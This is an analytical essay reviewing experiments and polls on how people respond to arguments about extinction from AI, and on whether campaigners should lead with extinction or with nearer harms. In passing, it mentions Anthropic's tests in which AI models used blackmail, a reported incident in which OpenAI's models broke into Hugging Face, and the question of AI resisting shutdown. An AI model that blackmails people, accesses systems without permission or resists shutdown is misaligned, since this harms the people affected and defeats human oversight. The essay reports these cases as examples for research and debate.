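Polls can show that people worry about AI, but not what made them worry. To measure the argument's effect, researchers have to present it to people and see whether their answers change.

The cheapest way to test how people respond to the argument is a pre/post design, in which researchers ask people a question, show them an article or a talk, and then ask the question again. This shows whether answers changed, but not why. Some participants will guess what the researchers hope to hear and answer accordingly. Others gave a hasty first answer and would have changed it even after reading something unrelated.

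A randomised experiment adds a comparison. Researchers assign people by chance to different material, so the groups are alike on average in age, politics, patience and everything else. If every group answers before and after, the effect of an article is

(change among people who read it) − (change among people who did not).

Any effect of answering twice is the same in both groups, so it cancels out in the comparison between them. Random assignment therefore rules out many explanations that a pre/post design leaves open. But readers can still guess how an alarming article is meant to affect them, and people who fill in surveys for money may not resemble the rest of the country.

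### Articles and videos

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to inform the public about existential risks, ran one of the earliest studies. Alexia Georgiadis reported it in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023). She carried out ten surveys of 50 people each, with no control group, and each survey tested one news article or video. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards.

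Georgiadis also asked people to list three events that could end humanity, starting with the most probable. She counted their awareness as raised if they added AI to the list or moved it up. On average, 40% of participants did so, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. This is an easy test to pass, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI in mind when asked again.

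Fifty people are also too few for a precise result. By the formula for the standard error, a survey of 50 in which 40% respond has a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points.

The margin of error is about 14 points, so the true share among similar people could be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Even if all ten items were equally effective, the highest and lowest results would typically differ by about 21 points by chance. The actual gap was 38 points, which suggests that some items did work better than others, but a ranking of all ten would be mostly guesswork.

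The same applies to the estimates of extinction. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would be about 4 points for one survey of 50 people and 1.3 points for all 500. The overall rise of 6.8 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although a 4-point difference between two videos easily could be. A larger sample would not make up for the missing control group, because participants could still guess what the researcher wanted and answer accordingly.

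Georgiadis found that videos did better than articles by an average of 4.8 points. But the videos also had different speakers and came from different outlets. Readers of her summary disagreed about why one CNN clip had done so well: one credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, and another the smooth delivery of the author James Barrat. Another reader warned that Prolific, the paid-survey website that supplied the participants, has unusually liberal and educated users.

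In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise following an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time*. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because awareness rose for 52% of those who read an item from *The Economist* but only about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted.

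Chance alone would produce a gap of about 19 points between the highest and lowest of seven such surveys, so the observed gap of 22 is weak evidence. It is slightly stronger because both Fox items scored low. But the Fox video raised estimates of extinction risk by about as much as the *Economist* item did, and by more than a second *Time* essay, whose co-author Otto Barten runs the Observatory.

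The follow-up also shows how few people had extinction from AI in mind at the time. Before they saw anything, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 named AI among their three likeliest causes of human extinction, and 12.3% did in April 2023. ChatGPT had become famous in between, and at least 80% of each April group knew of it. The earlier round included Dutch participants and the later one did not, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

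In a later pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article explaining superintelligence. Afterward, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many said so just to be agreeable.

### How easily the answers move

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) gives reason to distrust small changes in people's estimates. The group polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to end or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, and estimated again. Ten of the eleven arguments were real, and AI Impacts sets them out in full in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The eleventh was a decoy. AI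 Impacts introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

In the largest round, 20% of people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 points. If the arguments had no effect, and people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence that short written arguments had any effect therefore falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

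The decoy did almost as badly as the worst argument at raising estimates, as it should have, but readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Evidently people will call a text compelling even if it gives no reason for its conclusion. One participant rated a real argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts, which describes the poll as small and scrappy, found many of the responses hard to make sense of.

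The answer format also affected people's estimates. People given buttons, which included ranges such as "under 1%", began with lower estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it's hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. This noise has little effect on an average, but it inflates any count of people whose estimates went up. Georgiadis used such a count as one of her signs of raised awareness, and treated people whose estimates fell as if their estimates hadn't changed.

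In its first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, a split that chance would rarely produce. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance. The rounds were separate polls, so this wasn't a randomised comparison, but the result matters for public campaigns because people outside a survey usually hear from the other side too.

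The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. One reader of the results plausibly suggested that it gave many participants a reason to worry less. The text mentioned experts who put the chance of human extinction at 5%, whereas participants' own estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

### An audience at Harvard

A public lecture is closer than a paragraph in an online survey to how campaigners reach people. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected objections beforehand, including that systems trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

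Kestin and Soares asked people before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Attendees chose from seven ranges on their phones. About 180 people came, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and 89 could be matched across the two surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The people who had heard least about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all.)

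| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Overall, 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down, which is too one-sided to be noise of the kind AI Impacts found. The figures for each group are much less certain. The 60% figure for newcomers represents nine of 15 people, so the true rate among similar newcomers could be anything from about 36% to 80%. If each of the ten experts had been as likely to move up as someone who had heard "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none did, so the study can't establish that experts react differently from other well-informed people.

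The trend across the whole table is firmer, but it has several possible explanations. Newcomers had more to learn, and experts had presumably already taken the main arguments into account. Newcomers may also have been less able to spot a weak argument, or more eager to agree with the speaker. Attendees rated their own familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk may have given themselves lower ratings because they realised how little they had known.

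The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same statement in 2024. We can therefore learn little from the lecture about how indifferent or hostile people would respond, since most of them would not have attended.

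Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't persuaded. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Those who stayed had spent an hour in a room with the author and many people who agreed with him. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to agree with them but can't remove it.

Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. He and Kestin acknowledge the self-selection, the social pressure and the reliance on a single speaker. Their arithmetic is simple enough to check, so the larger concern about his involvement is which events get written up. A speaker whose audience was unmoved would have less reason to publish, so a few favourable studies by speakers would not show that such talks usually work.

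### Alarming articles and human-like language

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it as if it were human. Critics of the AI industry often complain that words such as "thinks" and "understands" exaggerate what the systems can do and feed hype and fear.

The researchers paid Americans with no computing background to read one of five packets, assigned at random and seven or eight pages long. Two packets explained language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. In each pair, only one packet described the system in human terms. For example, one said that nobody understood how language models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

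A fifth packet contained real articles about the dangers of AI: a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which AI models used blackmail. After the researchers removed people who failed a reading test, 815 remained, including 97 who had read this packet.

Human-like wording made no clear difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. They note that one reading session can't rule out a gradual effect from years of such language. But in a single article, campaigners probably don't need to worry much about whether they write that a model "wants" something or "is trained towards" it.

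The alarming articles did change people's views. The table gives the average change on five-step scales.

| Packet | Readers | Agreement that people may lose control of AI | Confidence in safety testing | Favourable view of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
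| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Alarming articles | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

In the bottom row, fear of losing control is slightly lower after people read alarming articles, probably because the researchers asked different questions before and after. They first asked about fairly mild possibilities, such as people relying too much on AI, and later about stronger ones, such as people being unable to turn it off. Fewer people will agree with a stronger claim, whatever they have just read.

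Readers of the neutral packets faced the same change of questions, and their agreement fell further. Readers of the alarming articles ended up about 0.2 points more worried than people who read the neutral packet on language models, and nearly 0.6 points more worried than people who read the one on recommendation systems. These differences are rough because they come from subtracting published averages. Hou and colleagues compared readers of the alarming articles only with their own earlier answers, and called the result inconclusive. But the differences show that measuring people before and after reading, without a comparison group, can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

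The same subtraction makes the other two effects larger. People who read neutral explanations came away with a slightly better opinion of AI. Relative to them, the alarming articles lowered both readers' opinion of AI and their confidence in safety testing by about half a step. The articles hardly changed readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers or on how far users and developers were to blame when AI caused harm.

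### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing damage. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and then replies to it. Calo and many others have made the same objection, arguing that attention is limited, so people who worry about extinction will worry less about biased algorithms, false information and lost jobs.

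*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments that tested this on 10,800 people. The participants were Americans in February and June 2024, and Americans and Britons in May. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

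The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from present harms, the group that read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
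|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

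The asterisks mark results that remain statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, the usual one-in-20 threshold would produce three or four false positives, so they required stronger evidence for each result.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of ending humanity. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and six of the seven estimates were increases. The exception was the impact rating in May, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The researchers measured impact again in June and found no fall. The reported probability implies that the true effect in June was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely.

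A null result doesn't prove there is no effect, and the article's title slightly overstates what its figures show. The two experiments also weren't identical, since each participant in May rated one present harm while those in June rated several, and half the people in May were British. Still, a simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.16 points out of ten, which would matter little even if it were real.

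Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The 2026 polls showed a similar order. Americans had heard far more about extinction by then but still ranked hacking and lost jobs above it.

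This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. But few critics were talking only about individual worry. Space on a newspaper's front page and time in a legislature are limited, so extinction could displace other subjects there even if every reader and voter cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas obscure documented harms. An online survey using five headlines can't test that claim.

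*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the broader objection into causal steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Critics claim, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk attracted investment, more money for AI could also bring more scrutiny of its faults.

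The objection gets only limited support from what governments and funders did in 2023, when extinction first became a prominent subject. Britain's AI safety summit that November gave most of its discussions of risk to extreme dangers. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs, and a group of American foundations promised more than $200 million for work largely about present harms. Nobody knows what these governments and foundations would have done if extinction had stayed out of the news. The objection might be right about particular conferences or budgets, but critics would have to show that case by case.

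### Lasting effects, action and understanding

All of these studies measured reactions in the same sitting or at the end of the same evening. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but she didn't contact her participants again. Contacting them and a control group after a month would be fairly cheap, and a campaign that pays for advertisements would surely want to know whether viewers remember them.

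There is even less evidence about what people do after hearing the argument. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants a chance to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports no results for it. The Existential Risk Observatory asked whether people would vote for a moratorium on AI, which is easier to say than to do. None of the studies tracked whether anyone wrote to a legislator, gave money or changed a vote. Since AI is a low priority for most voters, a rise of a few points in their estimates of the likelihood of extinction may have no political effect.

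Greater worry also doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. Researchers who compare themes and emotional tones mostly want to know which message changes people's views most, and campaigners count a higher estimate as a success. But the Harvard audience's average estimate was already 50.5% before the talk, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an average of 16.2%. The talk moved the audience further from the researchers. The audience may be right, particularly as it was asked to assume that nobody would restrain the companies, but if every increase counts as progress, the results can't show whether a message informed people or just alarmed them.

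The confidence results have the same problem. On a five-point scale, the Harvard attendees' average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. That may be right, but an hour with a fluent speaker can also make a subject seem clearer than it is.

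A better test would ask people to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off, and then to give the best objection to that explanation. Hou and colleagues tested comprehension with multiple-choice questions about the articles' contents, which mainly show that people had read them. Researchers could also give people strong and weak arguments and see whether only the strong ones changed their minds. The decoy about music was a small version of this second test, with about 45 readers, and people found most of the real arguments less compelling than the decoy.

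## Whether to speak of extinction or of nearer harms

A volunteer at the door has about a minute to explain why AI is worth worrying about. She may fear that it will kill everyone, but suspect that the man listening would care more about his job or his children. Campaigners disagree about whether she should start with extinction or with these nearer harms. Researchers can test how people respond to each message, but no experiment can settle whether it is honest to lead with a harm that isn't her main worry.

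### The case for naming extinction

Nate Soares wants speakers to name what they think is the central problem. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he approves of telling someone that AI is "your most likely cause of death", if the speaker believes it. He disapproves when someone who believes this says only that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons. He does not object to politeness, or to working with a senator where they agree.

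Soares argues on practical grounds that listeners get suspicious when the proposed remedy is too small for the danger. He had urged the drafters of SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill, to be more explicit about extinction. In his view, the bill would have required little more than annual safety reports, so politicians took it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a growing industry. One of the drafters concluded instead that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

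He puts more weight on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for comments, and five praised the book strongly. But famous strangers mostly didn't reply, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The praise is some evidence that blunt language doesn't put off every respectable reader, but it is little evidence about people who would never open a book on AI.

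A better argument for naming extinction is that some proposals make no sense without the risk of it. Job losses might justify retraining or a new tax, and harm to teenagers might justify age limits on chatbots, but neither is an obvious reason to forbid superintelligence everywhere. A campaigner who wants a worldwide ban will eventually have to explain what could be bad enough to justify one.

PauseAI has also had trouble recruiting people through other issues. One of its organisers hoped that people who joined for other reasons would come to worry about extinction, much as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The administrators of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. The organiser now wants the group to lead with extinction in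 everything it does. These were informal attempts, though, and copyright is a narrower subject than jobs or children.

### A test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should start with jobs and children. Their main evidence is an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

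Each person answered 15 questions in a format called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. When people rate messages one at a time, many give nearly all of them high marks. With MaxDiff, they have to choose, and picking the best and worst of four is much easier than ranking all 18.

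Each person saw 15 questions with four messages each, or 60 messages counting repeats. There were 18 different messages, so a person saw each one about 3.3 times on average, and each theme ten times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times. Because the messages were selected at random, the chance that a person never saw a given message was (14/18)¹⁵, or about 2.3%, so roughly 25 of the 1,063 people probably never saw it.

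The simplest MaxDiff score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| Message | Times shown | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One about jobs | 3,540 | 1,240 | 710 | +0.15 |
| One about extinction | 3,540 | 710 | 1,060 | −0.10 |

If people chose at random, each message would be picked as the best of four a quarter of the time and as the worst a quarter of the time, so it would score zero.

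Of the subjects in the real test, jobs scored highest, children also scored very well, and existential risk scored lowest. Weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. The three messages about children had similar scores, so the subject probably mattered more than the wording. People over 65 responded most strongly to both jobs and children.

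Extinction came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

The jobs theme may also be weaker than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their work but rarely connected it with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. People may therefore take a message about jobs seriously and respond by signing up for a course, without putting any pressure on legislators.

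### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why talk of extinction might fail. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. This reason draws on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded that they will die become defensive and cling more tightly to their existing beliefs. A listener told that everyone will die might therefore dismiss the speaker to avoid thinking about death.

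This is probably the weakest of the three. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories tried to reproduce a well-known result of the theory and found little sign of it. The experiments that Tannenbaum combined also suggest that frightening messages usually persuade people. And people evidently don't turn away from every story about death, since the AI stories that the public followed most closely, according to Trippenbach's own team, were about teenagers who killed themselves.

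The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose the longest task an AI system can manage grows from one hour to two in four months. Someone who expects another hour every four months will predict seven hours after two years, but if the length keeps doubling, it will be 64 hours. A person who makes this mistake will find sudden superintelligence far-fetched and see no hurry to regulate. But the mistake should also make people complacent about losing their jobs to AI, so it can't easily explain why jobs scored so much better than extinction.

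Third, people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Most adults have worried about money or a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Most people's picture of one comes from films such as *The Terminator*, which may make the danger look like fiction. This explanation fits the ranking best, and it also fits the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

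The team admits that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates when people hear about AI. The ranking can't provide that evidence, because jobs and extinction differ in many other ways. A listener might prefer the message about jobs because she thinks job losses are more likely.

### What people searched for

Data from Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a phrase, led the team to a similar conclusion. Between August 2021 and September 2025, worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed low overall, though they rose in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Britain's AI safety summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of the deaths of a Belgian man in 2023 and two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer in 2024 and Adam Raine in 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed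 near zero until August 2025, when they also rose after coverage of Raine's death.

The last change is the most interesting because it suggests that a story about one boy made people curious about the law, though it may just reflect news reports that mentioned regulation. Google Trends scales every line to the highest peak on the chart, so a large spike for one phrase makes the others look flat, even if many people are searching for them. "AI extinction" is also an expert's phrase. A frightened person might type "will AI kill us" instead, which the chart would not include. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative and say that surveys over time, or figures on donations and membership, would be better.

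### What the ranking leaves open

A MaxDiff test only compares messages with each other, so it can't show that any of them fails. Respondents choose one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message in every question, so the scores must average zero across all the messages, and some theme has to come last. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to write to their representative and one about extinction would persuade 10%. The extinction message could come last and still be well worth using. If the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%, the ranking could be the same, but both messages would be nearly useless.

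Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health would have scored about zero without one message that did very badly: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." A different writer might have produced stronger messages about extinction, or weaker ones about jobs. More participants wouldn't solve this, because they would still be choosing among the same 18 sentences.

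Messages about extinction can differ greatly. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of why AI systems might pursue unintended goals, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. On Wilson's scoring, the story raised concern by 1.88 points and the explanation of goals by 1.24. With only 25 readers for each text, differences this large would arise about 18% of the time if all four were equally effective. Still, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* recommends stories about people, though it warns that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power.

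The themes can also overlap. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) reports on parents who worry that AI could end humanity before their children grow up. A message about this worry would belong under both "children" and "existential risk", and it would give extinction the personal connection it supposedly lacks.

Choosing a message on a screen is very different from acting on it. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* defends blockades partly by citing a favourable poll, but concedes that answering a poll is "low-commitment". A better test would randomly assign people to read about jobs, children, extinction or something unrelated, and then count how many wrote to a legislator. If 5% wrote after one message and 7% after another, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference.

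The team also had a stake in the result. Two of its members work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already used its five-country survey to argue for connecting AI to everyday concerns. A third works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the fourth for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Nobody on the team was an obvious advocate for the extinction messages. Soares has the opposite stake, since his essay asks readers to order his book. A fairer test would have both camps write their best messages and someone else run it.

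### Fear, hope and confidence in regulation

An experiment at the University of Oxford comes closer to measuring whether talk of extinction works at all, because it had a control group. Johanna, who ran it for her master's dissertation, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to the control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles said that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

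| Question | Article with the largest effect | What went with a higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| How high is the risk from AI? | Fear, then mixed, then hope | Feeling afraid; finding the article credible |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, as one does medicines? | Hope, but the differences between articles could be chance | Feeling afraid; finding the article credible; believing that regulation would work |
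| Should some AI development pause for six months? | Fear | Feeling afraid; *not* feeling hopeful |
| Do you intend to read or talk about the risks? | Fear and hope, both with small effects | Any strong emotion, fearful or hopeful |

The frightening article raised the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. If the groups were equal in size, that is a rise from about 6 people to 27, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

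All three articles increased support for a federal agency. This result matters most to the dispute because it means that reading about an AI catastrophe can make people more willing to regulate. It doesn't contradict the MaxDiff ranking, since nobody in Oxford's experiment read about jobs, and an article about jobs might have increased support even more.

The results for a pause and for regulation suggest that campaigners with different goals should use different tones. Fear increased support for both, but hope seemed to make people less willing to stop development. A group that wants a new regulator can safely describe what regulators have achieved elsewhere, but the same reassurance may reduce support for a group that wants a halt.

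The third column is less reliable than the second. Johanna randomly assigned the articles people read but not the emotions they felt, so those who felt afraid may have already differed from the rest, perhaps because they distrusted technology. A reader of her summary pointed out that, because she used only one article for each tone, some other feature of the writing could also explain the results. Johanna herself urges caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

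### The effect of a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, went on to catastrophe, and ended with proposals for regulation.

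In the first round, at the end of July, the script argued that people should take catastrophe seriously because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the researchers replaced the appeal to the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

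Between the rounds, the researchers also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. The summary gives no scores either, so we can't be sure how much of the improvement was due to the incident. Still, the result is plausible and fits the idea that people need an example before they find a danger believable.

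Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Campaigners who want rules of this kind may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction. None of the six was a ban on superintelligence, so the finding doesn't help campaigners who want one.

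In September, blunt warnings about extinction reached a large audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives in a post on X that drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger backed him publicly. The following week, in the Politico poll that Blaze Media reported, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Ten months earlier, Trippenbach's team had written that most people would probably dismiss such stark messages.

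That prediction now looks too pessimistic about attention and concern, but it is harder to say how much the warnings changed anyone's mind. The team had cited polls from 2023 and 2025 in which about 60% of people were concerned about loss of control, and the break-in had already made the subject more concrete. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard about extinction.

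The polls don't refute the team's claim about mobilisation, because they measured opinions, not whether anyone wrote to a legislator or joined a campaign. September's warnings show that plain talk of extinction can get people's attention, but nobody has yet shown that it gets them to do much.

### What campaign groups tell their supporters

In their written advice, two campaign groups compromise between the positions of Soares and Trippenbach. The Center for AI Safety tells supporters to begin with shared values, such as wanting cars and medicines to work as intended, and to ask what the other person already worries about. But it also prefers "human extinction" to "existential risk", because ordinary people understand it. ControlAI recommends starting with what AI can do today, moving on to problems people already have with it, and only then raising the longer-term danger.

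Both groups need a way to get from the nearer harm to the larger one. The Center for AI Safety suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control of one's life, and that worries about bias may really concern whether AI systems learn what people want them to learn. Making these connections can help find common ground, but people who make them can also fail to listen. A man who fears for his job may be worried about paying the rent, and if someone tells him that his real worry is alignment, he will notice that he isn't being listened to.

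ControlAI relies more on comparisons. It points out, for example, that engineers designed cooling and containment for nuclear reactors before switching them on, because such features are hard to add later. ControlAI also advises supporters to quote company heads to sceptics. The dial tests suggest that this will often fail with conservatives, and that supporters would do better to describe an actual incident, as the Center for AI Safety advises.

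Neither group cites a test of its recommended order. Engagious put present harms first in both rounds, so its results can't show whether that helped. Starting with jobs might make a speaker seem sensible, or it might use up the listener's patience. The University of Zurich experiments did find that mentioning extinction has no consistent effect of distracting people from nearer harms, so campaigners at least needn't fear that.

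### Whether it is honest to lead with something else

Every speaker leaves things out, and doing so need not be deceptive. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about his grandchildren instead of his lungs. She hasn't deceived him, because she means what she says and he knows what she wants. A campaigner who leads with jobs is in much the same position if she believes that jobs are at risk and doesn't hide her other reasons.

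Campaigning on nearer harms becomes deceptive when people agree to something they would have refused if they had known the campaigner's reason for it. Suppose a father signs a petition for independent testing of chatbots because one of them encouraged a teenager to kill himself. The campaigner may privately hope that the same testers will later examine far more dangerous systems, but the father still gets the protection he asked for. If the petition also contains a limit on the size of all new AI models, which would do nothing for teenagers, she has used his fear to get his signature for something else. She could ask herself whether he would feel tricked if she later told him her main reason.

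Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about nearer harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would pass the father's test, because they would help his children too. The team admits that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even a strong law on nearer harms might not help much with catastrophic risk, because checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm takes different skills from checking whether a model would resist being shut down. The same law could, however, give inspectors access for both.

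The more drastic the demand, the harder it is to justify by a nearer harm. No campaign could honestly present a worldwide ban on superintelligence as a measure to protect teenagers from chatbots. Opponents would also point out the mismatch, and voters who felt misled might distrust everything the campaign said, including its accurate claims about harms.

Leading with extinction can be dishonest too. Someone who puts the risk at 5% shouldn't tell people they will probably die of it just to get more attention. One of Soares's readers, who doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, thought his advice to speak without embarrassment still applied to more moderate views. Someone with those views can say just as plainly that the threat is real and that society should be doing more about it.

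Campaigners who say the public has a right to decide about the risk of extinction have a further reason to mention it. People can't consent to a danger, or refuse it, if they have heard only about the threat to their jobs. A petition with a million signatures against AI in the workplace would be good evidence that people want protection at work, but it wouldn't show whether they accept the risk from superintelligence.

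## What citizens' panels on AI have concluded

Unlike a petition, which only shows how many people want something, a citizens' panel can show whether people would still want it after hearing the case against it. Organisers choose ordinary people, usually by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it for several days and say what should be done. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such panels, counts more than 1,000 worldwide, but admits that they are slow, expensive and hard to run on a large scale.

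### How a panel works

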